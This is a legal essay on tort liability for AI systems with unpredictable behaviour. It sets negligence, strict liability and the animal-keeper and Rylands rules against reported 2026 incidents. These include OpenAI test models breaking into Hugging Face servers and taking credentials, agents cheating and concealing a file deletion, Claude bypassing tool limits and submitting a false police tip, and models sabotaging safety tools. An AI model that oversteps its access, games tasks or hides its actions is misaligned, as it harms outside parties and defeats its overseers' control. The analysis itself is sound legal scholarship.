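# Liability for Harm from AI Systems Whose Developers Cannot Predict Their Outputs

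## What developers cannot predict, and how the law assigns the cost of accidents

Liability law for AI systems determines who pays when a system injures a person, damages property or causes financial loss. With most machines, a court can compare what went wrong with the design. After a brake failure, for example, it can check the wreck against the engineer's drawings, which show how the brake should work. This is harder with the most capable AI models, because the firms that build them do not write out the models' behaviour and often learn what a model will do by running it.

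Harm from an AI system usually involves three parties: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that puts it to work inside a firm or in a service for others, and the user who gives it a task. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are often deployers as well. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own GPT models, and Anthropic offers Claude in the same way. An injured stranger has no contract with any of these parties and so relies mainly on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of frontier models "anemic" and expects the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case, to govern the field until that changes.

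A developer's most natural defence is that nobody could have known the system would do what it did. This sounds like an excuse, since courts rarely blame people for what they could not foresee, but also like an admission that the firm released something it did not understand. The strength of the defence depends largely on what exactly nobody could have known.

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

Ramakrishnan defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The software that runs it usually adds an element of chance, so the same request can produce different answers. The developer cannot predict what the model will write in reply to a particular message, but this unpredictability about single outputs is fairly ordinary. A motor insurer cannot predict which of its customers will crash next year, but it knows roughly how many will and sets its premiums accordingly.

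Testers can learn the failure rates of AI models in much the same way. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models working as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Each rate in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

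OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A firm that gave each model a thousand such jobs would expect about eight cheating runs from the first and about 630 from the second, but could not predict which runs they would be.

More serious behaviour occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

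A failure rate can itself be unpredictable because it applies to only one version of one model. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same developer as Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs. The 25 scenarios are also not a sample of any particular firm's work. The counts may be too low, since AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. A cheating rate also does not measure damage. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow with the models' abilities even if the rate stays the same. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that small-scale cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but a cheating rate on ordinary tasks does not measure it.

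An unknown capability or tendency is a harder problem. Here there is no rate, because nobody has thought to count.

Such tendencies arise from how developers train models. They first fit the model to huge amounts of text. Then they improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring but never specifies the behaviour, so training also reinforces high-scoring methods that the developer did not imagine and would have forbidden. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by such methods.

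OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when the company reviewed one training run, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during the run and that training had reinforced them. It also found rare cases in which agents had begun to communicate with one another during training, although they had no tools for teamwork. OpenAI believes they had generalised from other training in which it did want agents to cooperate. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

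Testers can quickly measure a tendency that was previously unknown. After several surprises in the summer of 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using simulations to see whether it would launch unsanctioned attacks on outside targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of such attacks than for two earlier OpenAI models. A developer might have been justified in pleading ignorance of this tendency in June, but it would not have been by October.

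Developers can safely predict that somebody will misuse a capable model, but it is much harder to predict who will do it and with which request. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, recalls that state-sponsored hackers used Claude in an attempt to compromise American government systems. In CyberScoop, Anthropic's Jacob Klein gives the example of scanning for software vulnerabilities, where a single prompt "might be malicious, might be ethical".

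### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the test was meant to find the limits of its skill. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they reached it and searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test.

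The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the models ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials to the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026), in a 28 July update to its first public statement, added that the models had used four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. Inside OpenAI, the models caused an outage and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

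Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its investigators made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part the next day. Porcaro, citing Reuters, says OpenAI took nearly a week after the breach to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

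As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

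No one at OpenAI directed the breach or had Hugging Face in mind as a target, and the company calls it a "warning shot". But reward hacking was already well known, and OpenAI itself points to an example from a decade earlier. The test was also likely to encourage cheating. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during it. The event was a surprise if described narrowly ("an AI agent breaks into Hugging Face") but not if described broadly ("agents that cannot solve a test look for ways to cheat"). The choice between such descriptions is central to legal disputes over foreseeability.

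Anthropic's incident did far less damage. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did that the company had not intended. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that its owner had restricted with a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

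On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press story in Fortune, 2026). It had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page came from a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam. It never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police said in a statement that technology companies must take all steps necessary to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said that it was modifying its training. It also cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude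 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Nobody could have predicted that particular form on that particular site, but it is easier to foresee that a model performing tasks on random live webpages will eventually reach a form that matters to someone.

Both companies learned of these acts late, and finding past incidents is hard even for the firm that holds the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four other cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. An injured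 outsider could not carry out such a search. In all four cases, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The model's acts may have been surprising, but they resulted from a kind of human error that courts have dealt with for centuries.

### Negligence

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If he is right, the breach probably falls under the part of tort law that deals with accidents rather than deliberate wrongs. Most accident claims in the United States rest on negligence, which Porcaro describes as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a harm. The claimant has to establish five elements: duty, breach, causation, scope of liability and damages.

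Duty means that the defendant owed care to people in the claimant's position. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of common-law rules that courts often follow, recognises such a duty for nearly all conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Breach means that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Even if OpenAI should have monitored its tests more closely, Hugging Face would still have to show that closer monitoring would have stopped the models in time.

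A careless person is liable only for the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless, a limit called scope of liability or, in many court opinions, proximate cause. In a standard classroom example, someone who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots a playmate, but not if the child drops the gun on the playmate's toe.

A negligence claim requires damages, meaning a loss for which the law gives compensation. A claim over the Philadelphia tip would fail on this element, however careless the test was, because the message ended up as spam and caused the police almost no loss.

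Breach is where unpredictability matters most directly, and the best-known way of thinking about breach comes from a case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who looked after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is due, and leaving it out is negligent, when

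B < P × L

Juries seldom do this calculation, because judges usually just tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done. But the Hand formula has been very influential as an account of what "reasonable" means, especially among economists. They apply it to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with the expected loss it would remove.

Suppose a developer estimates that testing a model carries a 5% chance of a break-in at an outside company, which would cause a $10 million loss. Constant monitoring would cost $200,000 and lower the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 (4% of $10 million), so a developer that doesn't monitor is negligent. Rebuilding the test network would cost another $300,000 and eliminate the remaining 1% chance, but that would reduce the expected loss by only $100,000, so reasonable care does not require it. If the developer pays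 for monitoring but not the rebuild, and the break-in happens anyway, the outside company bears the whole $10 million loss.

### Strict liability and the missing probability

Under strict liability the developer would pay that $10 million, even though it had taken every precaution worth its cost. The claimant would not have to prove breach, but would still have to prove causation, scope and damages. American law applies this rule only in particular situations, such as keeping wild animals or carrying out ultrahazardous activities like blasting. In ultrahazardous activities, as Porcaro puts it, a serious risk may remain even if everyone exercises reasonable care. In the example, the leftover 1% risk amounts to an expected loss of $100,000 per test that no sensible precaution removes. Strict liability shifts this loss to the developer from the outsiders who bear it under negligence.

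The example assumed a known P, but whether a developer can estimate P depends on which of the four senses of "unpredictable" applies. A developer that cannot predict individual outputs can still estimate P from a failure rate. If nobody has measured that rate for the current version, somebody can, and the cost of measuring it counts as a burden like any other. Misuse depends on the choices of strangers, but a developer that monitors its own service may have better figures on it than anyone else.

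A firm cannot estimate P for a tendency it does not know about. It will not spend money to prevent a danger it has never heard of, so the claimant has to argue that it should have paid to look for the danger, and must then show what a search would have found. That is difficult for an outsider to do with someone else's research model. Strict liability avoids this inquiry, which Porcaro counts among its advantages because judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care required.

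### Purely economic loss

Neither rule helps much when people have lost only money. Courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock company carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship lost the use of the ship for two weeks. The Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because the propeller belonged to the shipowner.

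The usual justification for not compensating purely financial losses is that they can spread without any natural limit. Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts also tend to think that businesses can protect themselves by contract or insurance. They make exceptions, including for some kinds of professional advice, but they still apply the rule. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost trade because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage.

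Much of the harm that AI agents can do is of this sort. Hugging Face could argue that the models had interfered with its own servers, though whether copying data damages property is contested. A customer that lost a day's work because Hugging Face had to take machines offline would have a much weaker claim, however careless OpenAI had been. Strict liability might not help because, as Porcaro concedes, courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury and property damage, not of financial loss and data theft.

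Ramakrishnan wants courts to partly relax the rule for AI, so that claimants could recover in negligence for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A model that breaks into another company's servers would probably qualify, but one that merely gives a business bad figures probably would not.

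## How the law treats keepers of animals

Long before computers existed, courts had to decide who pays when something its owner cannot fully predict injures a stranger. Usually it was an animal, and common-law judges sorted the cases by species. An animal's keeper, usually its owner or whoever has possession of it, is strictly liable for the harm it does if it belongs to a wild or dangerous species, however tame the individual. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only with scienter, which means knowing that this particular animal has a dangerous tendency.

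### A monkey, two elephants and a camel

In *May v Burdett* (1846), the leading case on dangerous animals, a woman sued the owner of a monkey that had bitten her. She claimed that he knew the monkey habitually bit people, but did not accuse him of keeping it carelessly. After the jury found for her, his lawyers objected that her claim was defective because the bite might have been entirely her own fault. Lord Denman, the chief justice, rejected the objection. In the US Supreme Court's *Spring Company v. Edgar*, Justice Clifford explained Denman's view that the wrong lay in keeping the animal at all after learning of its "mischievous propensities". The owner therefore could not have defended himself by proving that he kept the monkey in a strong cage.

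Burdett allegedly knew his monkey was dangerous, but in *Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co* (1890), the exhibitors of an elephant had to pay the person it injured even though the jury found that they did not know it was dangerous. The legal handbook chapter *Section 42 Injuries By Wild Animals* explains that they kept the elephant at their own risk because elephants as a class are dangerous to people.

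Lord Justice Bowen's reasoning in that case became the standard account of the rule, and a judge in the Court of Appeal quoted it at length in *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940). Bowen wrote that if experience shows a class of animals to be dangerous, anyone who keeps one "takes the risk of any damage it may do", even though individuals may be tamed. He added that "people must not be wiser than the experience of mankind", and an exhibitor who trusts his own gentle elephant is putting his judgment above that experience.

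In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), the Queen's Bench Division took this reasoning about as far as it can go. The circus kept six performing Burmese elephants. Casebriefs' *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* describes how their trainer led them to the ring along a passageway, past a funfair booth where a married couple of very short stature were on show. Somebody had brought a dog into the booth, against the rules. The dog annoyed one of the elephants, which knocked the booth down and injured the wife.

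Mr Justice Devlin held the circus liable because *Filburn* had settled that elephants were a dangerous class, and the rule covered whatever an elephant did, whether from fright or bad temper. It made no difference that a third party had caused the trouble, that this elephant was highly trained and had reacted to the dog without savagery, or that Devlin thought it no more dangerous than a cow.

The court decided *McQuaker* on the ground that the camel did not belong to a dangerous class. The camel had badly injured the hand of a visitor to a zoo. His lawyer argued that a camel is a wild animal in England because nobody there uses camels for anything. The court replied that there were no wild camels anywhere in the world, so the camel was a domestic animal everywhere. The visitor therefore had to prove that the zoo knew this camel was likely to bite, and he had no evidence that it did. His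 lawyer suggested that the court should presume a zoo to be an expert on camels, but the evidence did not show that camels in general tend to bite, and a keeper from the London Zoo testified that he had never known one to do so.

The visitor's negligence claim failed for the same reason, and he recovered nothing despite the judges' sympathy. He had argued that the wire fence was too flimsy to stop the camel from reaching over it. Lord Justice Scott said the zoo had no duty to build a better fence because it did not know that the camel might bite.

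Courts elsewhere have applied different rules. In *Spring Company v. Edgar*, a buck deer had gored Ann Edgar in a park at Saratoga Springs in 1870. The US Supreme Court upheld her award of $6,500, but Justice Clifford accepted that a wild animal could become tame enough to count as domestic, until it returned to its wild habits and its owner learned of this. A court in Burma, where elephants did ordinary work, thought it would be unjust to make their owners pay without proof of carelessness. According to Lexplug's account of *Vaughan v. Miller Bros. "101" Ranch Wild West Show*, West Virginia's highest court went further and rejected the rule in *May v Burdett* for animals on public exhibition. Its reasons included that exhibiting them was a lawful business.

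### The Animals Act and the panicked horses

By the 1960s the English rules were so intricate that they needed reform. Committees in England, Scotland and New South Wales recommended abandoning strict liability for dangerous animals and relying on negligence. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, disagreed in 1967. It argued that the keeper of a dangerous animal creates a special risk and can insure against it more easily than the potential victim. The UK Parliament followed the Commission in the *Animals Act 1971*, which kept strict liability in a modified form.

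Section 6 defines a dangerous species by two conditions. The species is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands, and its fully grown animals normally have characteristics that make them likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or that make any damage they do cause likely to be severe. In the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls gave the tiger as an example that meets both conditions. Horses can do great damage, but they fail the first condition because they are commonly domesticated in Britain. Since that condition covers only domestication in the British Islands, the *McQuaker* camel might well count as dangerous today.

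Under section 2(1), the keeper of a dangerous species is liable for any damage the animal causes. Nicholls pointed out that this holds even if the keeper took every precaution or did not realise the animal was dangerous. Section 5 provides a few defences, chiefly that the damage was wholly the victim's fault, or that the victim voluntarily accepted the risk or was trespassing.

Under section 6, a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. The head of a household is also a keeper if a child under sixteen in that household owns or possesses it. Someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper, so an escape does not end the liability. A passer-by who catches a stray to return it does not become its keeper merely by doing so.

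Other animals come under section 2(2), which makes the keeper liable only if three conditions are all met:

- (a) the damage is of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it;
- (b) this likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
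- (c) the keeper knew of those characteristics.

An employee's knowledge counts as the keeper's if the employee had charge of the animal at the time.

Judges have had great difficulty with condition (b). In the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), Lady Justice Hale collected some of her colleagues' descriptions of the subsection, including "remarkably opaque", "somewhat tortuous" and "inept". The case arose from an accident shortly after midnight on 29 August 1996, when a horse ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car as he drove home, seriously injuring him. It was one of three that had stampeded out of a field about a mile away. Something that was never identified had terrified them so badly that they broke through an electric fence, a second fence behind it and a strip of undergrowth.

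The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate, so Mirvahedy could not win in negligence. His strict liability claim depended on whether bolting was the kind of characteristic that strict liability requires. Any horse may crash through a fence when frightened enough, though not when calm. The courts had to decide whether the owners, Dr and Mrs Henley, were liable for behaviour that was normal for a horse in that state.

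Earlier judges had disagreed about whether strict liability should apply when an animal behaves as any of its species would in the circumstances. In *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), where a horse kicked another rider on a hunt, Lord Justice Lloyd could see no sense in imposing it. But in *Cummings v Granger* (1977) the Court of Appeal had treated a guard dog's readiness to attack intruders as enough, although any untrained Alsatian in the same scrapyard would have behaved the same way. The victim lost her claim only because she was trespassing and had accepted the risk. In *Curtis v Betts* (1990) the owners of a bull mastiff were liable to a child it attacked while defending what it regarded as its territory.

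The House of Lords found for Mirvahedy by three votes to two, according to the New Law Journal. Nicholls accepted that there were policy arguments both ways. People who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should perhaps bear the risk, but the ordinary habits of common animals could also be "part of the normal give and take of life". He thought Parliament had already made that choice, and he read the statute's words as they stood. Those words do not cover a danger that is normal at all times. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the harm comes from its weight, which is normal for cows at all times, so condition (b) is not met.

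The Henleys did not know that anything had frightened their horses that night, but Mrs Henley knew that frightened horses run and may ignore obstacles. Hale held that this was enough for condition (c), which requires knowledge of the characteristic. A keeper who has that knowledge can be more vigilant and buy insurance without knowing when the danger will arise. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* describes a later Court of Appeal ruling that the keeper also need not know that the particular horse has ever bolted before.

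The characteristic still has to cause the damage. In a 2022 case about another escaped horse, reported in Horse & Hound, the judge found that the animal was probably "stationary and calm" at the time of the collision. A horse standing quietly in the road is dangerous to drivers, but not because it tends to panic.

### The American rules and the first bite

The latest Restatement addresses the same subject in three sections. Under section 22, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure people unless restrained. Section 23 imposes strict liability for harm by other animals if the owner or possessor knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies.

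Section 24 removes strict liability when the victim approached the animal to get some benefit from the contact, as a horse groom does, or when the law required the defendant to keep the animal. These victims can still sue for negligence.

The word "abnormal" in section 23 makes the American rule narrower than the English one. A horse that bolts when terrified is behaving normally, so Mirvahedy would probably have lost under the American rule. Simons's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* reproduces a comment from the previous Restatement that excused even the keepers of bulls and stallions, because the animals' extra danger is a customary part of farming. Simons also quotes the previous Restatement's example of an escaped bear that falls asleep on the road and is hit by a careful driver at night. The bear's owner is not strictly liable, because hitting a sleeping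 bear is not the kind of harm that makes bears dangerous.

The Restatement gives several reasons for these rules, and Simons finds most of them persuasive. Two are especially relevant here. First, strict liability makes people consider whether to keep a dangerous animal at all, a question that courts find hard to assess under negligence law. Second, it fits an idea of fairness based on reciprocal risk. Dogs and cats are so common that their owners impose small risks on one another, whereas a tiger's owner endangers neighbours who impose no similar risk in return.

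Legislatures have often imposed stricter liability on dog owners than the common law does. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, an owner is liable to anyone the dog bites in a public place or lawfully on private property, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew of it. Many other states have similar statutes. England has no such rule for bites to people, but section 3 of the Animals Act makes a dog's keeper liable without proof of scienter when the dog kills or injures livestock.

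New York kept the scienter rule and for some years gave owners of domestic animals further protection. Its highest court held in *Bard v Jahnke* (2006) that a victim could not sue such an owner in negligence. Bard, a carpenter, was repairing a dairy barn when a breeding bull that nobody had mentioned charged him. He recovered nothing because the farmer had no reason to know that this bull was vicious, even if it was careless to leave Bard alone with it.

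The New York Court of Appeals ended that protection in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). Rebecca Flanders was delivering a package when a dog of about 70 pounds slipped past its owner at the front door and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. The owner testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers said the dog snarled, barked and slammed into the windows during their deliveries, so loudly that anyone at home would have known.

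The court held that a jury could find from this that the owners should have known, which is enough for strict liability in New York. Scienter does not require that the dog has bitten someone before, although lawyers sometimes call it the "one free bite" rule. Earlier growling or snapping may be enough.

The court then overruled *Bard* and allowed Flanders to pursue a negligence claim as well. Judge Halligan wrote that *Bard* had given owners "little reason to familiarize themselves" with their animals' tendencies. An owner who learned nothing about those tendencies was safe from both kinds of claim. New York had also been isolated, since by the court's count 36 states expressly allowed negligence claims for injuries by animals and none of the other 14 had expressly rejected the Restatement's approach.

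### When ignorance excuses a keeper

An elephant's keeper cannot escape liability by showing that they didn't expect the animal to cause harm, but a dog's owner may be able to. The law treats them differently because of what people already know about each kind of animal. Elephants are known to be dangerous, so keeping one is even riskier when the keeper doesn't know how that particular elephant will behave, and the keeper bears that risk. Experience with dogs is reassuring enough that an owner may rely on it without testing each dog.

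Inability to predict a particular act does not excuse either keeper. Nobody could have predicted that one elephant would meet a dog in a passageway, or what would frighten the Henleys' horses, but the defendants lost both cases. A dog owner is excused only if they did not know of the dog's vicious tendency. An owner who has seen the dog snarl and lunge at strangers is liable if it later gets out and bites somebody, even if they built a good fence. Under *Flanders*, even an owner who could not have known of a vicious tendency may be liable for being careless in some other way.

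### AI systems as wild or domestic

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) suggests applying the division between wild and domestic animals to AI. He gives the example of a pet wolf that escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. The owner must pay, even if the wolf had always been tame. If the pet were a Chihuahua, the neighbour might have to show that it had been violent before. Scherer proposes that courts might treat especially risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, as wild animals, and systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record as domestic ones. He also compares AI systems to corporations, employees, children and prisoners, and does not choose between the five comparisons. A longer article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018), discusses the legal status of autonomous systems.

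The suggestion would appeal to outsiders like Hugging Face because, if a court treated a frontier model like an elephant, an injured stranger would not have to show what the developer ought to have discovered. But the "proven safety record" is Scherer's own addition. In *Filburn* and *Behrens*, an individual animal's good record made no difference. A safety record would matter only under something like the Saratoga deer rule, under which a wild animal can gain domestic status and later lose it.

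A new model's record may also cover only a few weeks of use, whereas the judges in *McQuaker* could draw on thousands of years of living with camels. It is also unclear whether the "species" whose record counts should be language models in general, one developer's models, or a single version. English law at least recognises this problem with animals. The UK Parliament included sub-species and varieties in its definition of a species, and in *Hunt v Wallis* (1994) a judge compared a dog with others of its own breed.

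Treating each version as a separate breed would fit the evidence better than putting all models in one class, since Gray Swan's cheating rates differed widely even between two models from Google. But each new version would then be a class that people have no experience with. A tiger is also dangerous wherever its keeper takes it, while the danger from a single model version depends on where it is used and what it is allowed to do. A model that only answers questions on a shopping website can do far less harm than the same model with passwords and permission to run code.

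A court could rely on a model's known tendencies instead of classifying it as wild. The choice between the English and American rules would then matter a great deal. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI knew that models sometimes cheat when they cannot solve a task, much as Mrs Henley knew that horses bolt when frightened. Under the English rule, as applied in *Mirvahedy*, that knowledge might be enough for liability, although nobody foresaw where the models would go. Under the American rule, OpenAI could argue in its defence that cheating is normal for frontier models.

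That answer would protect a whole industry from strict liability for a fault that all its products share. It would also be hard to reconcile with the reason for exempting owners of ordinary dogs, which is that many people own dogs and so impose similar risks on one another. Very few firms train frontier models, and Hugging Face was not exposing OpenAI to the risk of an equivalent break-in.

Scienter is a tolerable rule partly because one animal can do only so much damage before its owner learns that it is dangerous. An AI model can do far more, because many copies of it can run at once. If a model caused a serious accident once in every million tasks and performed ten million tasks a day, there would be about ten accidents a day. If news of the first took 81 days to emerge, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, about 810 accidents would happen while the developer could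 still say it did not know of the danger.

On the other hand, a developer can learn of a dangerous tendency faster than a dog owner can. One known incident reveals a tendency in every copy of the model, while each of a thousand dogs could have its own unnoticed vice. The developer can also run the model thousands of times before releasing it, and often has records of what it did afterwards. A New York court might compare those records with the noise at the Goodfellows' windows and ask why the developer missed the warning signs.

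In a large firm, an employee may have noticed a problem without the leaders understanding it, as happened at OpenAI before the breach. The English rule on employees would treat the company as knowing about the problem if the employees who noticed it were in charge of the models.

Under the exception in section 24, a customer who asks a model for help would have to prove negligence, because the customer approaches it for a benefit, much as a groom approaches a horse. The exception would not apply to Hugging Face, which sought nothing from OpenAI's test. However, the American strict liability rule covers only physical harm, which may not include copied data or stolen credentials. All these comparisons also assume that the keeper is known, but who counts as the keeper is itself in dispute when one firm trains a model and another deploys it.

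### Keepers and makers

The comparison between animal keepers and AI developers is weakest on the origin of the danger. A model's tendencies, including unwanted ones, result from its developer's choices in training, whereas a dog's owner may have trained it but did not design its instincts.

Animal law gives little guidance on traits that people deliberately create. The nearest English case is *Gloster v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2000), in which a police dog slipped its collar and bit an officer who was chasing a suspect. Lord Justice Pill thought the relevant characteristic was the ability of all Alsatians to respond to training, not a readiness to bite instilled by trainers. Lady Justice Hale disagreed. Both thought the claim failed on causation, so the decision did not depend on this question.

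Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, objects to the language that makes such comparisons attractive. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023), Kim argues that the metaphors of "autonomous" and "unpredictable" AI make human control seem to vanish. In Kim's account, a model's output results from input data, algorithms, statistics, software engineering and the environment in which people run it. Kim therefore describes harm as "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI, and sees the difficulty as tracing causation through the many people who contributed.

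Kim fears that policymakers may underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm, and that courts may fail to connect a harmful output with the human conduct behind it. The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both fears. "A model attacked another company" is an accurate headline, but it leaves out OpenAI's choices about the safeguards and the test.

Kim's argument is less convincing where it stresses that the relationship between a model's input and output is known and deterministic, because a developer who knows this still may not know in advance what the model will do. People's choices can also create a danger that none of them recognised. Kim does not take a side between negligence and strict liability, and showing that people are responsible for a system does not settle which should apply.

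The objection also has less force against the wild-animal rule than it might seem. Denman placed the wrong in the decision to keep the monkey, not in the monkey itself, and a court could say the same of a decision to train or run a dangerous model. Kim's point counts more heavily against borrowing scienter. The law usually excuses a dog's owner for not knowing about a hidden vice that came from nature or an earlier owner. A developer making the same plea would be asking to be excused for not knowing what its own training had produced.

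## How the law treats ultrahazardous activities

The common law also imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities, and the leading English case treats escaping water much like straying cattle.

### The reservoir and the forgotten shafts

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks wanted a reservoir to supply their mill in Lancashire, and left the work to an engineer and a contractor. The site lay above five old mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, and disused passages that led towards Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. According to the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), nobody appears to have known what they were. As the reservoir was filling, the water broke through the shafts under its own weight and flooded the mine.

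The mill owners had not been careless, but their engineer and contractor had, since they seem to have noticed the filled-up shafts. Paterson points out in *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* that courts did not yet hold people liable for the negligence of independent contractors. Fletcher could therefore win against the owners only if the owners were liable without fault.

In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who, for his own purposes, stores something on his land that would probably do harm if it got out does so "at his peril". He gave the examples of cattle that eat a neighbour's corn and fumes that drift from an alkali works, and said the rule was the same for "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches". The House of Lords agreed two years later. Lord Cranworth said that the owner was responsible "however careful he may have been", but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural"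 uses of land.

Blackburn's rule required some knowledge, because it applied to a thing that its owner "knows will be mischievous" on a neighbour's property. The mill owners knew that a large body of water could flood surrounding land. They did not know that the water had a way through to Fletcher's mine, but the rule did not require them to.

In the House of Lords case *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Hoffmann called *Rylands v. Fletcher* the first clear case of liability for an escape that nobody alleged to be intended or foreseeable. Earlier cases had mostly involved continuing nuisances, such as factory fumes, where the owner soon learns of the problem from the neighbour's complaints, whereas a single flood gives no such warning. Hoffmann also linked the decision to public fear of reservoirs after one at Bradfield, near Sheffield, burst in 1864 and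 killed about 250 people.

### How English law narrowed the rule

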